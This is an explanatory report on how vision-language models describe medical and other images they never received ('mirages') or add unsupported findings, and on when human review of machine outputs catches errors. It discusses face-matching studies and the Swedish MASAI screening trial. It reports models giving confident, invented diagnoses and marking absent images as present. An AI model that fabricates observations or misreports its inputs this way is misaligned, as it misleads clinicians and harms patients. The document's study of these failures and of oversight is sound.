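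A system can also report high confidence when it is usually wrong. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer in the Air Force, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. An operator who took the 90% literally would have expected about 10 mistakes in 100 identifications, when the actual number was about 75.

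The same can happen to any classifier that learns from examples. If the images in use differ from the training images in angle, season or sensor, things that are not targets may score as high as real ones, so raising the threshold may still leave many wrong identifications.

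## When a model reports what is not in the image

The classifiers in the last section return a label and a score, so their only possible error is a wrong label. Vision-language models answer questions about an image in sentences, so they can also describe details that the image lacks, or write a whole report on an image they never received. A person reading such a report may notice nothing odd.

### Misclassification, hallucination and mirage

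A classifier that answers "yes" to pneumonia on a real chest X-ray of a healthy patient has produced an ordinary false positive. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier of this kind in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. It answered yes or no for each possible finding and was wrong on about 28% of 1,852 questions.

A hallucination is a statement about an image that the image does not support. In an example from *MedHEval* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a model's report on a chest X-ray described an enlarged spleen, an organ the image did not show. The report also described a heart 16 cm across, which would suggest severe enlargement, but the patient's heart was not enlarged.

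A mirage is a model's confident description of an image it never received. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) introduced the term in *Mirage*. They asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to look for signs of a stroke on a brain scan but attached no scan. The model named the type of scan, described a large bright area in the left half of the brain, and diagnosed an acute stroke.

A hallucination adds a false detail to a real image, whereas a mirage describes an image the model never received. A mirage can still be correct. When Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to interpret a chest X-ray that they had not attached, it reported no acute abnormality, which is true of many patients. For those patients, a tally of false positives and misses would count the answer as a true negative, although the model had no evidence for it.

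Classifiers can also give answers about an image they were not shown, but they have no way to decline. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat, and their classifier still answered "yes" 84% of the time. Vision-language models can decline, and Google's Gemma 4 did so for most of the cat photographs, usually replying that there was no chest.

### How a model can answer without the pixels

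A language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. It calculates how likely each continuation is, given everything before it, and picks one of the likely ones. To let such a model process images, developers add a network that converts the picture into numbers and a layer that puts these numbers into the form the model uses for words. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model then processes the picture and the question as a single sequence.

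The picture is therefore only one influence on the answer. One question Asadi and colleagues used was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The wording implies that there is an X-ray and that it shows a fracture. In training text, replies to such a question probably name a fracture much more often than they say that the picture is missing. So the model can write a fluent answer from the question alone, and if one type of fracture is much more common than the others, the answer will often be right.

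Training may encourage models to report things that are not in the image. Asadi and colleagues suggest that models learn to ignore the image when the question alone is enough to predict the right answer, because training rewards a right answer however the model reached it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) adds that ordinary training includes no examples of how to respond to a blank or unrelated image. Both explanations are plausible, but Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not traced the mechanism inside the models.

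Misleading text can make models much less accurate at answering questions about images. As RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* reports, Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues at the University of Toronto gave ten models 200 radiology exam questions with images and four possible answers. The models' average accuracy fell from 59.5% to 14.6% when the researchers added a confident, expert-sounding statement in favour of a wrong answer. Random guessing would get 25%, so the models must often have followed the statement. On 200 questions without images, the same kind of statement lowered accuracy much less, from 84.8% to 63.7%.

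A model can also answer correctly without the image if the test's author chose questions that mostly have the same answer. Lotfinia and colleagues tested a language model that received only the text of each question. It answered "yes" to 92.6% of questions about whether a finding was present. On a set of X-rays in which every finding was present, it scored 91.8%, higher than any of the vision-language models that received the image. On a set in which slightly under half of the findings were present, it scored 46.4%, worse than a program that always answered "no".

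### Two hundred questions with no images

Asadi and colleagues built a test called Phantom-0 from 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them to AI models without the images. The categories included chest X-rays, skin conditions, birds, satellite pictures and handwriting. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

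The researchers counted a reply as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. Averaged across the categories, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction common in evaluations, telling the model to base its statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

The replies were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with textbook microscopic features. All of this detail came from the models themselves, though people often take detail as a sign that somebody has looked closely.

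The researchers used GPT-5, one of the models under test, to judge the replies, and asked it only whether each reply admitted doubt or a missing image. The mirage rate therefore measures how often models did neither, and may include some replies that described no image in any detail.

The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times in each of five medical categories, without providing an image. "Normal" and refusals were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma, other cancers, and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment. If an image failed to upload, such a reply could lead a clinic to send a healthy person for urgent tests. But the prompt encouraged a diagnosis, since it stated that there was one attachment and asked for a "final diagnosis". The researchers also tested only one model, and others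 may diagnose serious disease less often.

### Benchmark scores that survive without the images

Developers usually demonstrate how well a model interprets images with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. Asadi and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, with and without the images, and calculated a ratio:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

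On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. On individual benchmarks they kept between 60% and 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

Part of a model's accuracy without images is luck. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 answered 456 of 1,042 questions (44%) correctly without images and 61.5% with them, so its mirage score, the ratio of the two, was 71%. Random guessing among five options would get about 20% right. Measured from that baseline, GPT-5.1 kept about 57% of its advantage over guessing when the images were removed.

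Gemini 3 Pro seems to have depended on the images more than the average suggests. Asadi and colleagues also published counts from a separate analysis, in which it answered 32% of MicroVQA questions correctly without images and 68.8% with them. It therefore kept less than half of its accuracy without images, which conflicts with their statement that every model kept more than half on every benchmark. The two analyses may have used different settings.

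The researchers also trained Qwen2.5, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On questions held back from training, it beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The result shows that beating radiologists on a benchmark of this kind is poor evidence that a model can read X-rays. It does not show that a text model can diagnose patients without X-rays. The model had learned in training which answers tend to be right for questions written in this benchmark's style, and the radiologists had no such training. Doctors in a hospital are also not given four possible answers with clues to the correct one.

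Benchmark developers often look for such weaknesses by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. This can underestimate the problem. GPT-5.1 generally scored lower when Asadi and colleagues told it to guess than when they left out the image without telling it. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, it was more accurate with the image silently removed in 23 of 30 subjects, and more accurate when told to guess in five. The researchers infer that when the model is not told the image is missing, it uses patterns in the questions that it does not use when guessing.

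One proposed way to clean a benchmark is to delete every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. Doing this with three models removed 74–77% of the questions from three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% on the full benchmark to 15.4% on the remaining questions. The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, so a buyer who chose a model by its original score might have picked the wrong one.

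Again, chance explains some of the deletions. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. Many of the deletions could therefore happen even if the questions contained no clues. The researchers warn against reading the new scores as absolute measures of ability.

### Later models

The mirage rate varies greatly between versions of a model, and it has not fallen steadily over time. OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about scientific charts and measured how often its models answered anyway. It reported in the GPT-5 system card that its earlier model o3 answered 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with reasoning. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing inputs and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them.

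The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives 34% for GPT-5.1 and 89% for GPT-5.2, both with reasoning. OpenAI found that part of the increase came from prompts with strict format rules, such as to output only an integer, which GPT-5.2 followed instead of pointing out the missing image. With looser rules its rate was 54%, still well above GPT-5.1's.

Medical software often needs answers in a fixed form so it can enter them in a patient's record. *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in this situation. The models had to fill in a form with fields for a diagnosis, the reasons for it, and whether an image was present, but they could leave the diagnosis empty. Vohra sent 11,700 requests about chest X-rays, brain scans and moles, attaching no image and varying the supposed patient's stated age, sex and race.

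GPT-5.4 gave diagnoses for all 36 combinations of patient and image type, though not in every reply. Claude Opus 4.7 did so for only six, but when the supposed patient was a 65-year-old white man with a "skin mole", it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 replies. When Vohra changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion", Claude declined all 100 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a diagnosis in at most 3 of 100 replies for any stated patient, and in about 6 of 100 for a chest X-ray with no patient description.

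Gemini 3.1 Pro's low rate may be partly due to the form. A diagnosis field that can be left empty and a question about whether there is an image both make it easy for a model to indicate that the image is missing, and Asadi and colleagues' prompts included neither. The change in Claude's answers also shows that a test with one wording can miss a failure that another wording triggers.

The invented diagnoses varied with the patient's description. GPT-5.4's most common diagnosis for a 32-year-old Black patient's chest X-ray was sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, while for a 32-year-old white man it was a collapsed lung. Vohra notes that sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans, and melanoma in older white men, so the experiment cannot separate racial bias from knowledge of how common each disease is in each group. Either way, the diagnosis comes from the description rather than a scan,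 and a doctor may find it plausible because it fits the patient.

### Is a missing image a fair test?

Removing the image may be an artificial test, since a doctor who asks about an X-ray normally attaches one. Asadi and colleagues also found fewer mirages in the models' ordinary chat interfaces than when they sent questions directly to the models through software. But adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" raised the rates in the chat interfaces to about the same level. A user would rarely type that, but software may add it automatically, even if the file then fails to load.

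Asadi says this could happen in practice when a few images in a batch of uploads are corrupt or missing. He told Live Science, in *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate*, that the model may not report the problem and may still give convincing answers for every case. Vohra adds that software may fail to retrieve a scan or may pass on only the patient's description.

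Neither study measures how often images go missing in hospitals. If it happened once in 10,000 requests and the model produced a mirage in 60% of those cases, a service that handles a million scans a year would issue 60 reports on scans the model never received. A simple program could prevent most of them by rejecting any request without a readable image file, but it would not catch a blank frame or a scan of the wrong patient.

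The objection is fair about how often mirages occur. But the test would be useful even if uploads never failed, because it shows how much of a model's accuracy depends on having the image.

### Models that receive the image but make little use of it

Less drastic changes to the image give similar results. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) describes a test in which researchers covered the main skin lesion in 200 photographs and asked MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, to diagnose it. The model gave a diagnosis in 88% of cases, usually a common skin cancer. When the researchers had it describe the image first, it declined to diagnose in 72% of cases.

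A written report can also make the image almost redundant. In *ModaLens* (2026), a model answered questions about findings with 93.1% accuracy when it had the patient's image and the written report. It scored 91.3% with only the report and 77.3% with only the image, which is less than the 84.6% it would have got by always answering "yes". If a hospital gives such a model the radiologist's report along with the scan and asks for a second opinion, the model may largely repeat the radiologist's opinion.

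Lotfinia and colleagues replaced each X-ray with another patient's instead of removing it. The correct answer stays the same if both X-rays show the finding in question or neither does, and changes if only one shows it. The table shows how often each system changed answers that had been correct on the original X-ray.

| System | Answers changed, same status | Answers changed, opposite status |
|---|---|---|
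| Image classifier without text | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral Small 4 119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 0% | 0% |

A perfect reader would have 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, regardless of the image. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it changed, so the image affected its answers without making them more accurate. The other systems used the image, but they kept roughly half of their answers when the correct answer had changed.

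Ordinary misreading probably explains much of that half. Even the classifier, which has no question text to rely on, kept about 40% of its answers. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

Models can also hallucinate when they have more images than they need. *Trick-or-Treat* (2026) tested three leading models on synthetic clinical photographs. Even with the photograph alone, the models missed important findings or reported ones that were not there. When the researchers added a mismatched X-ray, the models reported findings in the photograph that seemed to fit the X-ray. A program that checks whether image files are present would not have helped in these cases, because none were missing.

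Methods for reducing hallucinations have had mixed results. Chang and colleagues built a test of 15,976 questions, ran it on 11 models and tried seven such methods. One method, OPERA, reduced the invented content in reports by the medical model LLaVA-Med, but slightly increased it in reports by the next version. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how often current ones hallucinate.

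### Looking for mirages inside the model

The words of an answer do not show whether the model used the image, so Ben-Levi and colleagues looked at activations, the numbers a network calculates between its input and output. They examined these with an image present, using open models, whose activations outsiders can read.

The researchers first needed examples of answers that did and did not rely on the image. If a model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, they labelled the answer mirage-like. If the model responded without the image that it could not answer, they labelled its answer with the image genuine. They reworded each question four times and looked for pairs of answers about the same image, one of each kind. This made it harder to guess the label from the subject or style.

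The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' activations to tell the two kinds apart. On radiology questions, a basic probe was right 75% of the time for the small model Ovis2.5-2B and 72% for the larger Qwen3-32B-VL, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe that used the difference between the two answers in a pair was right 97% and 96% of the time, respectively. On two harder benchmarks, the basic probe was right only 57–58% of the time for Qwen.

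Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages come in two forms. A model may answer directly from patterns in the text, or it may build an internal representation of visual content that is not in the image and answer from that. Removing clues from the questions would help with the first form but not the second. They present this as a hypothesis and leave experiments that could test the cause to later work.

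The labels are also only a stand-in for what happened inside the model. A model that correctly reads a normal X-ray still gets the mirage-like label if it would have guessed "normal" without seeing the image. Most hospitals could not use these probes, because companies that sell access to their models rarely let customers see the activations.

### What a checker can rely on

A careful reader of a model's explanation can find contradictions and medical mistakes, but cannot tell whether the model used the scan. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions that models wrote with and without an image. Even their small text-only model wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

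A model's confidence is also a poor guide to whether its answer depends on the relevant part of the image. Lotfinia and colleagues covered the part of the X-ray that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding, to see which correct answers depended on it. Models were no more confident in those answers than in the other correct answers.

Asking the model whether it received an image may also fail to reveal that one is missing. In Vohra's melanoma case, Claude marked an image as present on the form in all 100 replies. In 62 of the 94 replies with a diagnosis, Claude acknowledged in its written reasons that the image was missing but still entered a disease in the diagnosis field. If software had copied only the diagnosis into the patient's record, a doctor reading the record would not have seen that warning.

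A reviewer therefore needs to see the image as well as the model's report. Reviewers who open the file will notice immediately if the scan is missing, and can otherwise look for the enlarged spleen or fracture that the report describes, although they may not search carefully after reading a wrong suggestion. If they receive only the text, they can judge only whether it is plausible, which mirages usually are.

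An organisation can check the model with an image-removal test. It runs cases with known answers twice, once with the image and once without, and keeps the rest of the input the same, including any form or patient history. The prompt should not mention that the image is missing, since that can change how the model answers. The organisation then measures how often the model declines to answer without the image, and how much its accuracy drops when it answers anyway.

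The test cases need to include enough patients with and without each finding, because overall accuracy can mislead. In the *ModaLens* test, the model was 84.6% accurate when given neither the image nor the report. But its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was only 50%, which a model would get by giving the same answer for every patient.

A model can pass the removal test and still make poor use of images. Gemma 4 declined every question about findings when Lotfinia and colleagues removed the X-ray, but it repeated 46% of its originally correct answers when they swapped in an X-ray for which those answers were wrong. A thorough test should therefore include swaps. Swaps also imitate a real hospital mistake, in which one patient's scan ends up in another's file.

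Developers can reduce mirages too. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports that extra training cut the rate of mirages on blank or wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten base models. The remaining mirages came mostly from wrong images of the right kind, and the models also began to decline some valid images. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) used a separate program to check whether the image matches the question before releasing an answer. The program alone cut mirage rates from 57–75% across 14 models to 7.5%, but it cannot detect when a model receives the right scan and ignores it.

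Comparing a model's answers with and without the image shows less about a single report than about many cases. If the model reports no tumour either way, it may have read the scan correctly or repeated its default answer. The reviewer can conclude only that the model's answer adds no clear evidence beyond the patient's written details, so the reviewer has to read the scan as if there were no report.

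## The case for a human check and the conditions it depends on

A radiologist who reads a scan afresh can catch a fracture that a model invented, and a police officer who compares two photographs can throw out a wrong match. Organisations that rely on human review expect this to happen most of the time. Their expectation rests on five premises:

1. The machine's errors reach the reviewer.
2. The reviewer can recognise them.
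3. The reviewer's errors are independent of the machine's, so the two do not tend to go wrong on the same images.
4. The reviewer has time to look.
5. The organisation allows the reviewer to overrule the machine, expects it to happen, and acts on it when it does.

A check can let many errors through even if each condition it depends on is mostly met. Suppose, with invented figures, that a face recognition system makes 100 false matches and sends all of them to a reviewer. The reviewer has time to examine 90 of them properly and recognises 70% of those as wrong, so they reject 63. If investigators ignore one rejection in ten, the check stops about 57 of the 100 errors. The 70% may be too high if it comes from tests on ordinary pairs of faces, because the system's false matches may be the pairs that people also find hard to tell apart.

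### The case for checking

People and machines judge images differently, so each may catch some of the other's mistakes. A person can also use facts that are not in the image, such as where a suspect lives or which operation a patient had last year. Green (2021) criticises such checks in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, but he fairly describes their appeal as combining the algorithm's accuracy and consistency with a person's judgement about the individual case.

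*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the best evidence that the errors differ. Participants took a proficiency test for forensic laboratories with 20 difficult pairs of face photographs, 13 showing the same person and 7 showing two different people. They rated each pair on a scale from "different people" to "same person". The accuracy figures below give the chance that a participant rated a same-person pair above a different-people pair, so guessing would score 50%.

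| Who judged the pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 106 novices (students and police officers without experience of the task) | 76.2% |
| 10 neural networks | 87.6% |
| 37 super-recognizers (people with an exceptional natural ability to identify faces) | 88.0% |
| 16 trained forensic examiners | 91.0% |
| 19 forensic laboratories, deciding as groups | 97.4% |

The researchers then averaged the ratings of small groups. Groups that mixed human experts with neural networks scored between 92% and 99%, and almost always did better than groups of only people or only networks. Among pairs of different people, those that the networks scored as more similar tended to look less similar to the human participants.

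The test had only seven pairs of different people, so the particular pairs chosen could partly explain this disagreement. The result also supports one way of combining judgements, in which people and networks rate the pairs separately and a formula averages their ratings. In most police and security work, a person instead sees the machine's suggestion and accepts or rejects it.

### Green's objection

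Green argues that rules requiring human oversight mostly fail to protect anyone. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement.

His first objection is that people cannot do what the rules require of them. In most of the research he reviews, people follow bad advice from algorithms and overrule good advice, and neither training nor explaining the algorithm's output fixes this. He also points to an old difficulty with automation, which is that agencies adopt an algorithm because it is more accurate than their staff and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

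Green's second objection, a political one, is that if a rule requires a person to check the output, an agency can answer any complaint about a flawed system by pointing to that person. When the system causes harm, the blame falls on the operator instead of the managers and companies who chose and built it. His example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false face match. The police chief blamed the investigation and said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

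The Home Office responded to the bias in the Police National Database's search software by pointing to human checks that the laboratory had not tested.

The first objection may be weaker for images than for the systems Green mainly discusses. Much of his evidence concerns scores that predict behaviour, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. A judge cannot see the answer by looking at the defendant, but a reviewer comparing two photographs has the evidence on the screen. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he considers it an open question how far oversight can improve.

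The second objection would still partly apply even if reviewers were good at their job, because managers could use them to avoid responsibility for choosing a poor system. Green proposes requiring an agency to justify the algorithm in writing before adopting it, include evidence that the proposed human check works, and submit the justification to public review. The agency would then have to show that the five premises hold.

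### How two imperfect judges combine

The benefit of adding a second judge depends on how the two judgements are combined and on whether both judges make errors on the same images. Suppose a machine misses 10% of targets and a person misses 20%. If a target counts as caught when either one flags it, and their errors are independent, the pair misses 10% × 20%, or 2%, of targets.

If their errors are correlated, more targets escape. A correlation of 0 means that the errors coincide no more often than chance, and a higher correlation means that they coincide more often. For a machine that misses a share m of targets, a person who misses a share p, and a correlation r, the share that both miss is:

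m × p + r × √(m × (1 − m) × p × (1 − p))

With m = 0.1 and p = 0.2, this is 0.02 + 0.12 × r. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 8% of targets missed, compared with 10% for the machine alone, so the second judge catches a fifth of the machine's misses. With no correlation, it would catch four-fifths.

If both must agree before anything counts as a target, and their errors are independent, the pair finds 90% × 80%, or 72%, of targets. The table adds an invented 5% false positive rate for both the machine and the person.

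| Rule | Missed, independent errors | Missed, correlation 0.5 | False positives, independent errors | False positives, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Person alone | 20% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Either may raise a flag | 2% | 8% | 9.8% | 7.4% |
| Both must agree | 28% | 22% | 0.25% | 2.6% |

Correlated errors reduce the main benefit of each rule. The "either" rule catches fewer of the targets that one judge alone would miss, and the "both" rule lets through about ten times as many false positives as it would if the errors were independent.

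An organisation that chooses the "either" rule usually needs another stage to deal with the extra false positives. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes such an arrangement in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, where two radiologists read each scan without seeing the software's result. A scan that the software scored above a set level went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

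When a person reviews only what the machine has flagged, a target counts only if the machine reports it and the person confirms it. This amounts to the "both must agree" rule, so even a skilled reviewer cannot recover a target the machine missed.

### Which errors reach the reviewer

Most uses of face recognition satisfy the first premise only for false matches, which reach a reviewer. No reviewer checks the cases where a live camera misses someone or a search ranks a person too low for its candidate list.

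*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* shows what a similar arrangement would miss in medicine. An AI system scored past mammograms from 1 to 10. The sample included 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 305 interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a negative screening and the next scheduled one. The system gave its top score to 92.7% of the cancers found at screening, 40.0% of the interval cancers, and 9.1% of the scans from women with a negative result.

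By these percentages, about 1,002 of the 1,254 cancers received the top score. If radiologists had read only the scans with that score, they would not have read the scans for the other 252 cancers, 69 of which radiologists had found. The system also gave its top score to 122 scans that showed no cancer to two radiologists but came from patients with cancer, which is why a second judge is attractive.

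The same figures give a rough estimate of how much the errors of people and machines overlap. The system gave a lower score to 20% of the cancers, and the radiologists missed 24%. If these errors had been independent, both would have missed about 5% of the cancers, or 61. They both missed 183, a correlation of about 0.56. The radiologists had read the scans years earlier, without the software, so the overlap must come from the images and the tumours themselves. Some interval cancers were probably invisible or did not yet exist at the time of the scan, so no reader could have found them.

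### How well people match unfamiliar faces

People are usually worse at comparing strangers' faces than at recognising friends and relatives, though they tend to assume they are equally good at both. They recognise friends and relatives easily, even in poor photographs, but *Matching Faces Against the Clock* reports a usual error rate of 10–20% for comparing strangers with good photographs taken on the same day.

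White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested officers at the Sydney Passport Office who had more than eight years' experience on average. In one test, 30 officers had ten seconds to decide whether a photograph on a screen showed the student standing at their desk. They accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else and rejected 6% of the genuine ones.

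Checking real passports is probably harder than this test. The genuine photographs in the test were only a few days old, while a passport photograph can be years old. The researchers had to choose each impostor from 17 students of the same sex, while a real fraudster can look for a passport whose owner resembles them.

In a second test, officers and untrained students compared pairs of photographs taken years apart. Together, they correctly judged 71% of the same-person pairs and 89% of the different-people pairs. The officers took much longer than the students but were no more accurate overall. The officers also scored 79% on a standard face matching test, compared with 81% for the general population.

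Officers' years of service made no detectable difference to their scores on any of the tests. White and colleagues suggest that officers do not improve with experience because they rarely find out whether their decisions were right. Scores varied widely between officers, with some scoring 100% and others below 70% on tests where guessing would get 50%.

Checking the results of a face search is even harder. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) showed people a passport applicant's photograph and eight similar faces that software had selected from more than a million passport images. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick it out or decide it was not there.

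Passport staff who used such software in their daily work were right 48% of the time, the same as untrained participants. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50% but caught no fraud. Seven specialist examiners scored 69%. They picked the wrong person less often than the other groups but were just as likely to say the applicant was absent when their photograph was there.

The task was difficult partly because faces had changed, since the photographs of adults were taken nearly ten years apart on average. But these changes cannot explain why people picked somebody from lists that did not include the applicant. White and colleagues attribute those mistakes to the software's ability to find close lookalikes in a huge database.

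Choosing better reviewers helps. On the same kind of candidate lists, the seven super-recognizers Towler and colleagues tested scored 76%. But experts with similar accuracy can make very different errors. In the forensic proficiency test, nearly a third of the super-recognizers' errors were confident statements that two different people were the same person. The forensic examiners never made this kind of error, and they answered "inconclusive" in 9% of cases, compared with 0.3% for the super-recognizers. The examiners' caution is a considerable advantage when the evidence could send somebody to prison.

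The examiners' skill depends on having time. In one earlier test, they outperformed students when they saw the faces for 30 seconds, but not when they saw them for two. On the proficiency test, they spent an average of 8.7 hours on 20 pairs, or about 26 minutes a pair. Staff at the Australian Passport Office checked about 60 candidate lists a day, so they could not have worked at that pace.

The second premise therefore holds for only some reviewers, and a job title or long service is weak evidence of which ones. These tests may also overstate how well people check a machine's verdict, because the participants weren't told what the machine had concluded. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* reports that people find it harder to overrule a wrong label than to judge the faces without one.

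### When the combination does worse than the machine

If the machine is better than the reviewer, giving the reviewer the final decision can make the results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

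The differences here are in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by how widely individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. Two experiments with the same design illustrate the difference.

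| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task know better when to trust the AI. People who classified birds well could reject the AI's mistakes and learn from its correct answers, but those who could barely detect fake reviews had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong, so they overruled more of its right answers than its wrong ones.

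The hotel reviews may be the closer comparison for a police force that checks a modern face recognition system. In the forensic proficiency test, the neural networks scored 88% and the novices 76%, so an officer without special ability would probably be less accurate than the system, at least when the photographs are good. On blurred images from security cameras, the officer could be more accurate.

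Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, two of the most common ways to help reviewers, made no significant difference on average. Vaccaro and colleagues think researchers should give these methods less attention. They see more promise in dividing the work so that the machine and the person each do the part they are better at, but only three of the experiments had tried this.

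These averages should not decide any particular case, because results varied greatly between experiments and many of the participants were online workers or students doing tasks that researchers had invented. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination. When people and AI are about equally good, chance helps decide which scores higher in a given experiment, and the combination is then compared with that higher score.

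Overall accuracy counts all errors equally. A reviewer who rejects 20 false matches and 25 true ones makes the results less accurate, but a police force may still prefer the reviewed results if a false match means arresting an innocent person. An organisation has to decide which kind of error it wants the reviewer to reduce, then measure both kinds with and without review.

### The Swedish breast screening trial

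The best evidence that a human check can work comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's national breast screening programme. In European screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial tested whether software could decide which scans need the second reader. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to either the usual double reading or reading with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

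In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but the marks stayed hidden until they turned them on, which they were told to do only at the end of their own reading. Hernström and colleagues told the radiologists to recall women whose examinations were in the highest-risk 1% for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

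The table combines that paper's results with the follow-up of at least two years reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
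| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, the radiologists did 44% fewer readings, found 29% more cancers and made almost the same number of false positives. Chance alone would not readily explain the rise in sensitivity (p = 0.031).

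The design met several of the premises unusually well. At least one radiologist read every scan, whatever its score, so a person could still find a cancer in a scan that the software had rated low risk. Most of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year, and they could form their own view before seeing the software's marks. A wrong recall led to further tests, not directly to treatment, and a biopsy could settle whether a suspicion was right. A police operator checking a list of similar faces has few of these advantages.

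The trial does not show whether the radiologists improved on the software, because it had no group in which the software decided alone. It compared people using AI with people working without it, a comparison in which Vaccaro and colleagues also found an average benefit. The trial also cannot separate the effects of the risk scores, the marks, and the instruction to recall the women at highest risk.

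### Did AI support reduce interval cancers?

Interval cancers matter because they include those that screening missed, and they tend to be more aggressive. Their rate was 12% lower in the AI group than in the other group (a ratio of 0.88). The data are reasonably compatible with a true ratio from 0.65 to 1.18 (the 95% confidence interval), so AI support could have an effect anywhere from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, including no difference.

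The researchers designed the trial to test non-inferiority, meaning that AI support is not worse than the usual method by more than an agreed margin, in this case 20%. The trial would therefore succeed if it could rule out a ratio of 1.20 or more. The upper limit was 1.18, so it narrowly succeeded. This result is useful because a method that saves 44% of the readings could be worth adopting even if it misses as many cancers as the usual method.

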